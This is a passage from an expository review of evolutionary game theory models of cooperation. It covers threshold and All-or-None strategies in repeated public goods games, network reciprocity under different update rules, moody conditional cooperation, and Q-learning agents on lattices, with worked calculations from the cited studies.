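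With proportional imitation in a large population, the effects add up simply. If people compare themselves with random members of the whole population, the average contribution rises when

0.6 × variance between group means > average variance within groups.

At least 62.5 percent of the variation in contributions must therefore lie between groups. If groups of four form at random, only about 25 percent of the variation lies between them, and contributions fall. Zhang and Perc (2016), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, express the same conflict with the Price equation, which separates competition between groups from competition within them.

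The order of comparisons also matters. If people first copy the top earner in their own group, a group that gave 20, 20, 20 and 15 settles at 15 each, and the group in the table settles at 5 each. This lowers contributions, but it also makes them equal within each group, so members of the first group now earn 29 each and members of the second earn 23. If members of the second group then copy the first, their contributions rise.

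### Threshold strategies

In the calculations so far, players copy contributions. In other models, players use an action-based rule to respond to each other's actions during a game, and a payoff-difference rule between games to copy the response rules of people who earned more.

Boyd and Richerson published an influential model of this kind in 1988. Each player has a threshold, k, and cooperates in the first round, then in each later round if at least k of the others cooperated in the previous one. In a group of four, a player with a threshold of 0 always cooperates, one with a threshold of 3 continues only if everyone else cooperated, and one with a threshold of 4 never cooperates, even in the first round. Choi and Huhh (2021), in *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game*, restate the model and ask which thresholds are stable, meaning that a few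 players with a different threshold could not spread.

Suppose players in the standard game can give only 20 or nothing, and ignore the endowment, which everyone gets anyway. In a group where everyone has a threshold of 3, each player earns 12 per round. A defector who joins three such players earns 24 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the others stop contributing. If δ is the probability of another round, cooperating pays more when 12/(1 − δ) > 24, or δ > 0.5. Choi and Huhh's general condition is

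δ > (c − b/n) / (b − b/n),

where n is the group size, c is the cost of contributing and b is the total benefit that a contribution produces. Here c = 20 and b = 32, which again gives 0.5.

Lower thresholds fail this test. Players with a threshold of 2 keep contributing when one groupmate defects. The defector then earns 24 every round, while the contributors would earn 12 even without her.

A threshold of 3 isn't fully secure either. As long as nobody defects, players with lower thresholds behave and earn the same as those with a threshold of 3, so they can become more common by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can spread.

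### How mistakes can stabilise cooperation

Choi and Huhh then let cooperators defect by accident with probability ε. Accidents shorten cooperation but also reveal differences between thresholds. If one member defects by accident, players with a threshold of 3 stop contributing. A more tolerant player in their group contributes alone in the next round and loses 12, so tolerance no longer spreads by chance.

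Accidents can even make tolerant thresholds stable. When everyone has a threshold of 2, cooperation survives one accident in a round but not two. If one player always defects, the first accident by anyone else ends cooperation. With δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, cooperation lasts about 16 rounds on average without a defector and about 5 with one. The defector earns twice as much per round while cooperation lasts, but it ends too soon for them to gain overall.

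Applying Choi and Huhh's conditions to the standard game with δ = 0.95 gives these ranges:

| Threshold | Accident rates at which it is stable |
|---|---|
| 3 | Above 0 and below about 15% |
| 2 | About 2% to 25% |
| 1 | About 22% to 28% |

More tolerant rules require more accidents, because otherwise a defector can exploit the group for too long. The model is harsh in that nobody resumes cooperation after a breakdown.

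### How conditional cooperators become common

A stable rule doesn't necessarily spread when few people use it. With δ = 0.95, a game lasts 20 rounds on average. In the first round, a player with a threshold of 3 earns 12 less than she would by defecting. She recovers this loss only if all three groupmates have the same threshold, in which case she earns 12 in each of the remaining 19 rounds. If p is the share of such players and groups form at random, she does better than a defector when 19p³ > 1, so p must exceed 37 percent.

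In groups of ten with the same marginal return, full cooperation is worth 60 a round to each player, five times as much. But a player who demands full cooperation now needs nine groupmates who demand it too, so p must exceed 60 percent.

In *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014) ask whether family ties could solve this problem, since relatives are more likely to share an inherited rule. Their model places people in bands within larger ethnolinguistic groups. In bands of ten, cooperators who need only three contributors, including themselves, can spread after a few interactions if relatedness within the larger group is around 0.07. At lower relatedness, they may need more than 100 interactions. Rules that require 80 percent of the band to cooperate spread only in small bands with high relatedness and many interactions.

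The tolerant rules that spread more easily do not take over, because defectors also benefit from the contributions. The population settles at a mixture with cooperators in the minority. Boyd and colleagues also conclude that the 1988 model overestimated the relatedness that conditional cooperators need, because it underestimated how often several of them end up in the same band.

### All-or-None

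Threshold rules are a small subset of the possible action-based rules. Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, considered every rule that specifies a first move and a response to each possible number of contributors in the last round. There are 64 such rules for groups of four and 4,096 for groups of ten. Players copied one another's rules according to the Fermi rule.

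The most successful strategy was All-or-None, in which a player cooperates only if everyone did the same thing in the previous round. After one accident, everyone defects for a round. Since that round is unanimous, they all cooperate in the next one. All-or-None players also exploit unconditional cooperators, so unconditional cooperators cannot spread by chance.

But this result depends on how much cooperation pays. Pinheiro and colleagues mostly used a marginal return of 0.85, compared with 0.4 in the standard game. With a return of 0.4, someone who defects once against three All-or-None players earns 24 and then 0, instead of 12 twice. The totals are equal, so even a small chance that the game ends after the first of those rounds makes defecting more attractive. For infinitely repeated games, Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in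 multiplayer games*, give the condition that the multiplier must be at least 2n/(n + 1). For four players this minimum is 1.6, which is exactly the multiplier in the standard game.

A longer memory helps deter defection. *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024) examines players who cooperate only if each of the last K rounds was unanimous. With K = 2, a defector in the standard game gains 12 once and then loses 12 in each of the next two rounds, so defecting isn't worthwhile if the game is likely to continue. An accidental defection also interrupts cooperation for two rounds instead of one, which may be why the rule does best with an intermediate memory and in small groups.

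### Reciprocity in larger groups

Hilbe and colleagues studied a multiplayer version of tit-for-tat, the rule of repeating the other player's last move. A player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of groupmates who cooperated in the previous round, as if she were copying one of them at random. Over a long game, she earns the average of the others' payoffs, whatever they do. In a generous version, she forgives some defections at the risk of earning less than the others.

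In simulations with a multiplier of 2, generous rules were the most common in groups of fewer than six, while unconditional defection and other selfish rules won in larger groups. Copying a random groupmate helped cooperation get started in small groups, because defectors can't gain an advantage over a player who does this.

To see why size matters, let s measure how closely the others' payoffs follow a generous player's own. If she earns 10 less than under full cooperation, her groupmates earn on average 10s less, so a lower s means more generosity. Hilbe and colleagues show that defectors can't invade if

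s > 1 − 1/(n − 1).

The limit is 0.67 in a group of four and 0.95 in a group of 20, which allows little forgiveness. *Subduing always defecting mutants by multiplayer reactive strategies* (2021) similarly reports that in large enough groups only the strictest threshold should remain stable.

The simulations kept the multiplier fixed as groups grew, so each contribution returned less to the contributor. Part of the apparent effect of group size therefore comes from the lower marginal return. Pinheiro and colleagues kept the marginal return fixed, and All-or-None did well in groups of every size from two to ten. Which assumption is realistic depends on the public good. A fixed marginal return suits a lighthouse, which a larger group can share without anyone getting less light, while a fixed multiplier suits a fixed catch of fish, which has to be divided among the group.

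A larger population may have the opposite effect from a larger group. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated two-player games and found that populations of 1,000 reached almost full cooperation even when helping cost 95 percent of the benefit it produced, as long as players often tried new rules, while populations of 100 mostly did not. Nowak attributes the difference to variety in large populations, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation that allows defectors to invade. Whether this holds for larger groups is still an open question.

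### Conditional contributions and competing groups

Most of these models allow only two actions. Zhang and Perc let players contribute any share of their endowment, using 27 rules that respond to the others' average contribution. They simulated 20 groups of 20 people. Successful rules spread within each group. Groups sometimes fought, and the group that contributed more was more likely to win and replace the other.

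Contributions fell from half the endowment to below a tenth within 20 generations, then gradually rose to about 80 percent. When only unconditional rules were allowed, contributions stayed near zero. About 90 percent of the population ended up with a cautious rule that prescribes contributing nothing while the others give less than half on average, then steadily more as their average rises, up to the full endowment when they give everything. Players who simply matched the average remained rare because a few unconditional givers could lead them to contribute, and free riders then exploited the matchers.

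In the example group, the cautious rule would end cooperation quickly. The players see averages of 10, 11.7, 13.3 and 15 among the others, so they next give 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10. In the third round, nobody gives anything. Even if everyone starts by giving 19, contributions fall to 18, 16, 12, 4 and then 0, because the shortfall from full contribution doubles each round. The rule works in the simulations because players start by expecting full contributions and never contribute the wrong amount by mistake.

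*Super-additive cooperation* reports that in models where cooperation varies continuously, even rules that respond only to a partner's last move are flexible enough to undermine cooperation, and repeated interaction alone leads to little or none. These models exclude mistakes, which Choi and Huhh found can stabilise conditional cooperation.

### Copying people with prestige

People may also consider how someone became successful. *Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games* (Battu and Srinivasan, 2020) simulates 100 agents. Each agent has a threshold and usually donates when the number of donations in the last round exceeds it. Each donation is one unit, and all agents share twice the total equally. Donating raises an agent's prestige by one point, and free riding lowers it by one.

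After ten rounds, each agent compares herself with a random other and copies that agent's threshold with probability

1/(1 + e^(−η × prestige gap)) × 1/(1 + e^(−β × payoff gap)).

Each gap is the other agent's score minus her own, and η and β are her sensitivities to prestige and payoff, respectively. Battu and Srinivasan found high levels of donation when β was below 0.6 and η was at least as large as β. With strong prestige (η = 2) and weak payoff (β = 0.1), half the agents ended up with a threshold of zero. With η = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the median threshold was 23, so most agents still cooperated conditionally. Agents did not cooperate when β was 2, even with η also at 2.

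These results partly reflect how the scores are calculated. Over ten rounds, a steady donor earns 10 less than a steady free rider but gains 20 more prestige points, so even equal sensitivity to earnings and prestige favours the donor. With η and β both at 0.5, a free rider is about 150 times as likely to copy a donor as the reverse.

The failure at β = 2 probably arises because the model multiplies the two probabilities, not because payoffs outweighed prestige. Multiplying them means that an agent rarely copies anyone who does much worse on either score. A free rider would copy a steady donor with a probability of about two in a billion, and a donor would copy a free rider even less often. If agents instead added the two weighted gaps and made one comparison, donors would have the advantage whenever η was more than half of β.

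### When players remember only recent payoffs

Copying a response rule requires more information than copying an action. The agents in Battu and Srinivasan's model know each other's thresholds, but in a group where everyone cooperates, an observer cannot tell thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 apart from actions alone. In most two-level models, players also know how well each rule does on average over many games and partners.

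*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2023) drops the assumption about payoffs but keeps the one about rules. Players meet in pairs and can give their partner a benefit b at a cost c to themselves. Between games, they compare either their expected payoffs or only their payoffs from the last round.

| Benefit relative to cost | Cooperation with expected payoffs | Cooperation with last payoff only |
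|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 37% |
| 10 | 98% | 51% |

When players remember only one payoff, how often a rule earns more than another matters, but how much more it earns hardly does. Suppose b = 10, c = 1, and cooperators forgive a defection with probability 0.6. In a long game, a defector averages 6 a round, while cooperators who meet each other earn 9. But in any given round, the defector has a 60 percent chance of earning 10. Players who compare only their last payoffs will therefore copy the defector more often than the cooperators.

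When players remember two rounds, the defector is ahead only if her partner forgave her both times, which happens 36 percent of the time. This is why Glynatsi and colleagues found that remembering two or three payoffs brings cooperation close to the level under perfect memory. When players remember only one payoff, cooperation lasts only if they forgive less than half of all defections, however large the benefit.

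These results come from two-player games, but the same reasoning applies to strict thresholds in a group of four. A player who defects against three players with a threshold of 3 comes out ahead only if the game ends after the first round. With δ = 0.95, that happens 5 percent of the time, so even players who remember only one payoff would usually see that defecting had done worse.

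## Predicted cooperation on networks and in overlapping groups

On a network, players interact only with their neighbours, so cooperators with cooperative neighbours earn more than cooperators surrounded by defectors. Many models predict that cooperation rises when neighbours stay fixed and cooperators form clusters, an effect called network reciprocity. Whether a model predicts this effect depends largely on its update rule.

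### How clusters survive when players copy the best earner

The idea goes back to Nowak and May's 1992 simulation, in which players copied their highest-earning neighbour. It also works on Grujić and Lenaerts's four-by-four grid, with T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose four players in a square block cooperate and the other 12 defect.

1. Each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns 10. Each of the eight defectors next to the block meets one cooperator and three defectors, and earns 9.
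2. These eight defectors all see a cooperator who did better than any defector they can see, so they switch to cooperation.
3. The four remaining defectors each meet two cooperators and earn 14. Their cooperating neighbours now meet three cooperators and earn 15, so the last four defectors switch too.

Everyone cooperates after two rounds, although any single player could have earned more by defecting. A lone cooperator would earn nothing and immediately switch to defecting. People who played this game in Brussels ended up cooperating only about 30 percent of the time.

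Nowak and May gave each player eight neighbours and set R = 1, T = b and S = P = 0. In *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth call this a "weak" prisoner's dilemma, because a player who meets a defector earns nothing whether they cooperate or defect. They add that the simulation behaves much the same if cooperating with a defector is slightly worse than defecting.

Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, works out when clusters of cooperators grow. Along a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a border cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while a border defector has three and earns 3b. The defectors switch if 5 > 3b, which means b < 5/3. The border cooperators also have cooperating neighbours one row further in who earn 8, so they switch only if 3b > 8, which means b > 8/3.

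Defectors have an advantage at corners. A defector at the corner of a square block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5b. If b > 8/5, this is more than even the cooperators with a payoff of 8 earn.

| Value of b | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8/5 | Only clusters of cooperators can keep growing |
| 8/5 to 5/3 | Both kinds of cluster can grow, and about 30 percent of players cooperate |
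| 5/3 to 8/3 | Only clusters of defectors can keep growing, but a three-by-three block of cooperators survives |
| Above 8/3 | The three-by-three block disappears |

*Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) gives the same range, 5/3 to 8/3, for rectangular blocks of cooperators at least three players wide and three long. In the narrow range where both kinds of cluster grow, most starting positions lead to roughly the same level of cooperation. For other values of b, the level of cooperation depends strongly on where the cooperators start.

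In *Necessity and Chance*, May describes a version where players also play against themselves. Both kinds of cluster then grow when b is between 1.8 and 2, and the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318. May derives this number, 12 ln 2 − 8, from the symmetrical pattern that spreads from a single defector, but doesn't know why it also fits irregular patterns.

### Why random copying weakens clusters

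Imitate-the-best protects the edge of a cluster of cooperators because players there can see how well cooperators do further inside. The Fermi rule removes much of this protection, since a player compares herself with only one random neighbour. If b = 1.8, for example, a border cooperator earns 5 and the defectors across the border earn 5.4. Under imitate-the-best, she copies a cooperator further inside who earned 8, so she keeps cooperating. Under the Fermi rule, she has a 3/8 chance of picking a defector, whom she will probably copy. Border defectors are less likely to copy her, so the cluster shrinks.

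Random copying also makes straight borders ragged. This hurts cooperators even when b is lower, because they gain ground along straight borders and lose it at corners.

In simulations from *Beyond pairwise strategy updating in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2012), cooperators who compared themselves with one neighbour at a time needed clusters of about 76 players to survive. Typical clusters were much smaller when players used more information from their neighbourhood.

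Researchers have also mistaken effects of the update rule for effects of the game. Hauert and Doebeli found that a lattice often reduced cooperation in the snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. They attributed this to the game's payoffs. In *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez trace the difference from Nowak and May's results to the update rule. Nowak and May had used imitate-the-best, whereas Hauert and Doebeli used the replicator rule, a form of proportional imitation.

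However, network reciprocity can survive some randomness. May reports that cooperators and defectors still coexist for a broad range of b when players sometimes copy lower earners, occupy irregular positions, or update at different times. The models therefore differ more in how much noise clusters can withstand than in whether clusters can help.

### Why moody players cooperate equally on every network

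Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues replaced payoff copying with the moody rule fitted to the Madrid experiment. Their prediction follows from a short calculation.

Let x be the share of players who cooperated in the last round. If people meet at random, the share of cooperators around each player is also about x. Those who have just cooperated do so again with probability d + γx, and those who have just defected cooperate with probability a + βx. The share in the next round is therefore

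next x = x(d + γx) + (1 − x)(a + βx).

This is a mean-field equation, which means that it replaces every player's neighbourhood with the population average. With d = 0.38, γ = 0.62, a = 0.15 and β = −0.1, it becomes

next x = 0.15 + 0.13x + 0.72x².

Cooperation stays constant when next x equals x, so

0.72x² − 0.87x + 0.15 = (x − 1)(0.72x − 0.15) = 0.

The solutions are x = 1 and x = 0.15/0.72, or about 0.21. Their stability depends on the slope of the right-hand side of the equation for next x, which is 0.13 + 1.44x. At 0.21 the slope is 0.43, so small departures shrink by more than half each round. At 1 it is 1.57, so small departures grow. If one player in a hundred defects in an otherwise cooperative population, cooperation falls to half within ten rounds.

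Starting from 60 percent, the equation gives

0.60, 0.49, 0.38, 0.31, 0.26, 0.23, 0.22, 0.21.

Cooperation in Madrid also fell from more than half to around 20 percent. But the rule's parameters came from that experiment, so the match shows that the rule is consistent with the data but doesn't show that it can predict a new game.

The full model adds players who cooperate 80 percent of the time and players who cooperate 20 percent of the time, whatever their neighbours do. If a tenth of the population is of the first type and the rest are moody, overall cooperation rises from 21 to 27 percent. Nearly all of this increase comes from the new cooperators, since the moody players' cooperation rises by less than one percentage point.

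Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 players on a square lattice, a random network and a scale-free network, where a few players have very many connections. Cooperation settled at the same level on all three, and the mean-field equation predicted it accurately. The type of network affected only the first few rounds and how earnings were distributed among players.

Clusters could in principle matter here, because moody players who have just cooperated respond strongly to their neighbours. At the stable level, however, only about a fifth of moody players have just cooperated, and the rest respond slightly in the opposite direction. If all of a player's neighbours switched from defection to cooperation, her own probability of cooperating would rise on average by only

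0.21 × 0.62 − 0.79 × 0.1 ≈ 0.05.

A cluster of cooperators therefore does little to sustain itself.

The moody rule's simplicity limits what it can predict, because payoffs enter it only through its fitted parameters. With the Madrid values, the stable level of cooperation is a/(γ − β), so raising a from 0.15 to 0.20 would increase cooperation from 21 to 28 percent. But the model doesn't predict whether a higher multiplier would raise a, or by how much.

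### Letting moody behaviour evolve

In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez tried to link moody conditional cooperation back to payoffs. They gave each of 1,000 simulated players her own randomly drawn parameters for moody conditional cooperation and let her revise them after every round. The payoffs were T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5. They compared several revision rules on lattices, on scale-free networks and in a population where partners changed every round.

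| How players revise their parameters | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|
| Copying higher earners | Depends on the network, and often zero |
| Copying a random neighbour | Stays near its starting level on average |
| Moving towards a best response | Zero |
| Reinforcement learning, with an aspiration level between P and R | About 30 percent on every network |

Under the copying rules, usually only one set of parameters survived, and it differed from one simulation to the next. Under reinforcement learning, many different players survived, but their parameters clustered near the values fitted to human players. Adding people who always defect didn't change how the learners behaved, but it lowered cooperation to 25 percent when these defectors made up a fifth of the population and to 20 percent when they made up two fifths.

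Of these rules, only reinforcement learning matched the experiments in the level of cooperation, the moody pattern and the lack of a network effect. The match is qualitative, and Cimini and Sánchez acknowledge that the experimental data were too noisy to compare parameters person by person. The simulated players in their model also have moody behaviour built in, which Ezaki and colleagues objected to.

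The predicted level of cooperation depends on players' aspirations. When aspirations were between R and T, cooperation was about 50 percent. When players adjusted their aspirations to recent earnings, cooperation was about 20 percent, and average aspirations stayed between P and R. When aspirations were between S and P, mutual defection satisfied players, and cooperation could survive only on fixed networks, where cooperators can form clusters.

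That last case contradicts an earlier suggestion by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues that networks may make no difference under any rule that ignores neighbours' earnings. These learners ignore everyone else's earnings, but the network still affects their behaviour. The case also poses a problem for reinforcement learning as an explanation of human behaviour. Ezaki and colleagues needed aspirations in exactly this range to produce the moody pattern, but Cimini and Sánchez call such low aspirations "at least questionable".

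### Copying with incomplete information

In more recent theoretical work, *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) study how much players need to know about one another for copying to support cooperation. In their game, a cooperator pays c to give each neighbour a benefit b. One player at a time considers changing her action. She looks at s of her k neighbours and is somewhat more likely to copy those who earned more. If she also takes her own earnings into account, she may keep her current action.

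Wang and colleagues assume weak selection, meaning that payoffs affect choices only slightly. They count cooperation as favoured if a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

In a large population where players ignore their own earnings and look at two or more neighbours, cooperation is favoured when

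b/c > k.

Looking at more than two neighbours makes no difference. If players give their own earnings the same weight as each neighbour's, the condition becomes

b/c > (ks + k − 2)/(s − 1).

With four neighbours, this gives the following minimum values of b/c.

| Neighbours consulted | Own earnings ignored | Own earnings included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payoffs have no effect | Never favoured |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
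| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |

Under weak selection, a rule where a player compares herself with one neighbour, such as the Fermi rule, never favours cooperation, however large the benefit. This is because a cooperator helps all her neighbours but not herself, so she tends to earn less than they do. She compares better with people two steps away, who don't receive her help directly. If a player ignores her own earnings and chooses which of two neighbours to copy, those neighbours compete with each other. A cooperator who wins this competition also gains a cooperating neighbour.

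For public goods games, Wang and colleagues let each player host a game with all her neighbours and join the games they host. If players ignore their own earnings and look at two or more neighbours, the multiplier in a large population must exceed

(k + 1)² / (k + 3 + (k − 1)C).

C measures clustering, which is how often two neighbours of the same player are also neighbours of each other. On a square grid with four neighbours, C is 0 and the minimum multiplier is 25/7, or about 3.6. Since each game has five players, this corresponds to a marginal return of 0.71. As players give more weight to their own earnings, the minimum rises towards 5, where the marginal return is 1 and contributing no longer reduces a player's earnings. A more clustered network makes cooperation easier, because the people who benefit from a cluster's contributions are more often members of it.

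Wang and colleagues also report that when clustering is low enough, players should instead rely more on their own earnings and look at fewer neighbours. By their formula, this exception requires a population smaller than (k² + k + 2)/2, where k is the number of neighbours. With four neighbours, that means fewer than 11 people. On larger networks of this kind, looking at more neighbours never makes cooperation harder.

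### Aspiration levels on networks

The condition that Zhou and colleagues proved for aspiration rules to favour cooperation under weak selection, R + S > T + P, is the same on every network. When payoffs barely affect choices, every player cooperates about half the time, independently of her neighbours. She therefore earns an average of (R + S)/2 per neighbour when she cooperates and (T + P)/2 when she defects, and the action that satisfies her more becomes slightly more common.

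The condition is easier to meet if players aspire to more when they defect. Let A_C and A_D be the aspiration levels of players who have just cooperated and just defected. Cooperation is more common when

R + S > T + P − 2(A_D − A_C).

With T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, players must aspire to over 1 more per neighbour when they defect than when they cooperate. In the game with costs and benefits, the difference must exceed c. This threshold doesn't depend on b, so making cooperation more useful to others wouldn't help.

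The weak selection that makes these results robust also keeps cooperation close to 50 percent, so the condition shows only whether the level is slightly above or below half. It can't explain why people in the grid experiments cooperated only 15 to 35 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not apply when payoffs affect choices strongly. In Cimini and Sánchez's simulations, where payoffs had a strong effect, the network did matter when aspirations were low.

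### Real groups and shared members

Many people belong to several groups, and modellers often have to guess who is in each one. The usual method treats each person and all her neighbours in the network as one group. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues compared these groups with real ones, the co-authors of each paper, using data on 13,861 physicists and their 19,465 papers. On average, a paper had 2.76 authors but a physicist had 6.44 co-authors across all her papers, so the usual method creates groups that are much too large.

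In the simulated public goods game, cooperators contribute a fixed amount to each of their groups. With the real groups, multipliers between 1 and 2 were enough for cooperation. A multiplier of 2 in a group of average size gives a marginal return of 0.72, similar to the threshold on the square grid. Cooperation increased as copying became less random and was highest when players copied their best-earning neighbour.

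Larger groups usually made cooperation harder in artificial networks with groups of three, five or seven. Under imitate-the-best, groups of five or seven sometimes failed to reach full cooperation even with very high multipliers. Well-connected players earn a lot because they belong to many groups, and others copy them whether they cooperate or defect.

The same problem makes another result look stronger than it is. When each cooperator divided a fixed budget among all her groups, cooperation could spread even with multipliers below 1, where contributions destroy value. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues explain that well-connected cooperators contribute so little to each group that they practically free ride. Their neighbours see their high total earnings and copy their cooperation, although the earnings come from belonging to many groups.

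### Why it helps to look at different groups

In *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) vary where players get their information. Each player belongs to g groups of n people and plays a public goods game in every group. When she revises her action, she picks s of her groups, looks at q other members of each, and copies one of these people. She ignores her own earnings and is slightly more likely to copy higher earners.

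The effect of this rule depends on a single number, which Lin and colleagues call information diversity. It is the probability that two of the people she looks at come from different groups:

D = (sq − q)/(sq − 1).

Cooperation is favoured when the multiplier exceeds

n(g − 1)/g + n/(gη), where η = 1 + g(n − 1) / ((1/D − 1)(g − 1)(n − 1) + 1).

When D = 0, η is 1. The next table applies the formula to groups of four, with each player in two groups.

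| People consulted | D | Minimum multiplier | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three from one group | 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Three from each group | 0.60 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Two from each group | 0.67 | 2.59 | 0.65 |
| One from each group | 1 | 2.29 | 0.57 |

Cooperation does better when players see one person from each group than when they see everyone. As in the earlier calculations for separate groups, comparisons within a group favour the free rider, while comparisons between groups can favour cooperators.

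But belonging to more groups doesn't help. When each player belongs to six four-person groups instead of two, the minimum multiplier is 3.37 even with the most diverse information. A player's behaviour in one group then has little effect on her total earnings, most of which come from groups that the player copying her doesn't belong to.

The standard laboratory game has a multiplier of 1.6, which is below every threshold in the table. The model also predicts cooperation at lower multipliers when players ignore their own earnings. If a player who looks at one person from each group also includes her own earnings, the minimum multiplier rises from 2.29 to 3.08. Real people are unlikely to ignore their own earnings, since Kovářík and colleagues' participants paid to see them much more often than their neighbours'.

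Lin and colleagues proved that greater diversity makes cooperation easier in every social dilemma they define, when all players belong to the same number of groups and all groups are the same size. In simulations, this also held for less regular networks, including one based on US Senate committees. Like Wang and colleagues' results, the proof assumes weak selection, so it ranks update rules but doesn't predict how many people will cooperate.

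### Q-learning on networks

Q-learners can cooperate without copying anyone. Zheng and colleagues describe a comparison of simulated players in public goods games on a lattice. Some players followed the Fermi rule and others used Q-learning. The Q-learners could tell whether cooperators or defectors were more common around them. They started cooperating at a substantially lower multiplier than the Fermi players, and this threshold fell further when they could stay out of the game. Cooperation was strongest when they gave weight to past experience and future rewards.

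In overlapping groups, Q-learners' cooperation rose in two sudden jumps as the marginal return increased, first from none to a moderate level and then to a high one. Cooperators and defectors formed a chessboard-like pattern, almost the opposite of the solid clusters that payoff copying relies on. This pattern aided the first jump but hindered the second.

Ku and colleagues asked how much information such learners need. They placed 2,500 players on a lattice and gave each between 1 and 12 neighbours. The payoffs were T = 1.1, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.1, so the temptation to defect was small. Cooperation was highest with about three neighbours. On scale-free networks, it was highest among players with four neighbours.

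With one neighbour, players almost always defected, except when they tried a random action. With three, a typical spell of cooperation lasted about six rounds and a typical spell of defection about 15. With 12, players had 13 situations to learn about, one for each possible number of cooperating neighbours. They rarely encountered the more cooperative ones, so they kept changing their choices and seldom cooperated for more than one round in a row.

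Patience mattered more than the exact number of neighbours. When the discount factor γ was 0.7 or lower, hardly anyone cooperated, whatever the size of the neighbourhood. By contrast, the reinforcement learners of Cimini and Sánchez reached about 30 percent cooperation without looking ahead at all.

When players copy high earners, well-connected players tend to cooperate and their neighbours follow. But among Ku and colleagues' learners, the best-connected players almost always defected. An experimenter could look for this difference on a network where some participants have many more neighbours than others.

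The study may not isolate the effect of information. A player with more neighbours sees more people, but she also plays against more people, and each has less influence on her average earnings. Cooperation might fall for either reason. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could keep the number of opponents at 12 and show players the actions of only three. The simulations also ran for two million rounds, compared with 25 to 60 in each treatment of the grid experiments, so a session with human players would probably end long before they finished learning.
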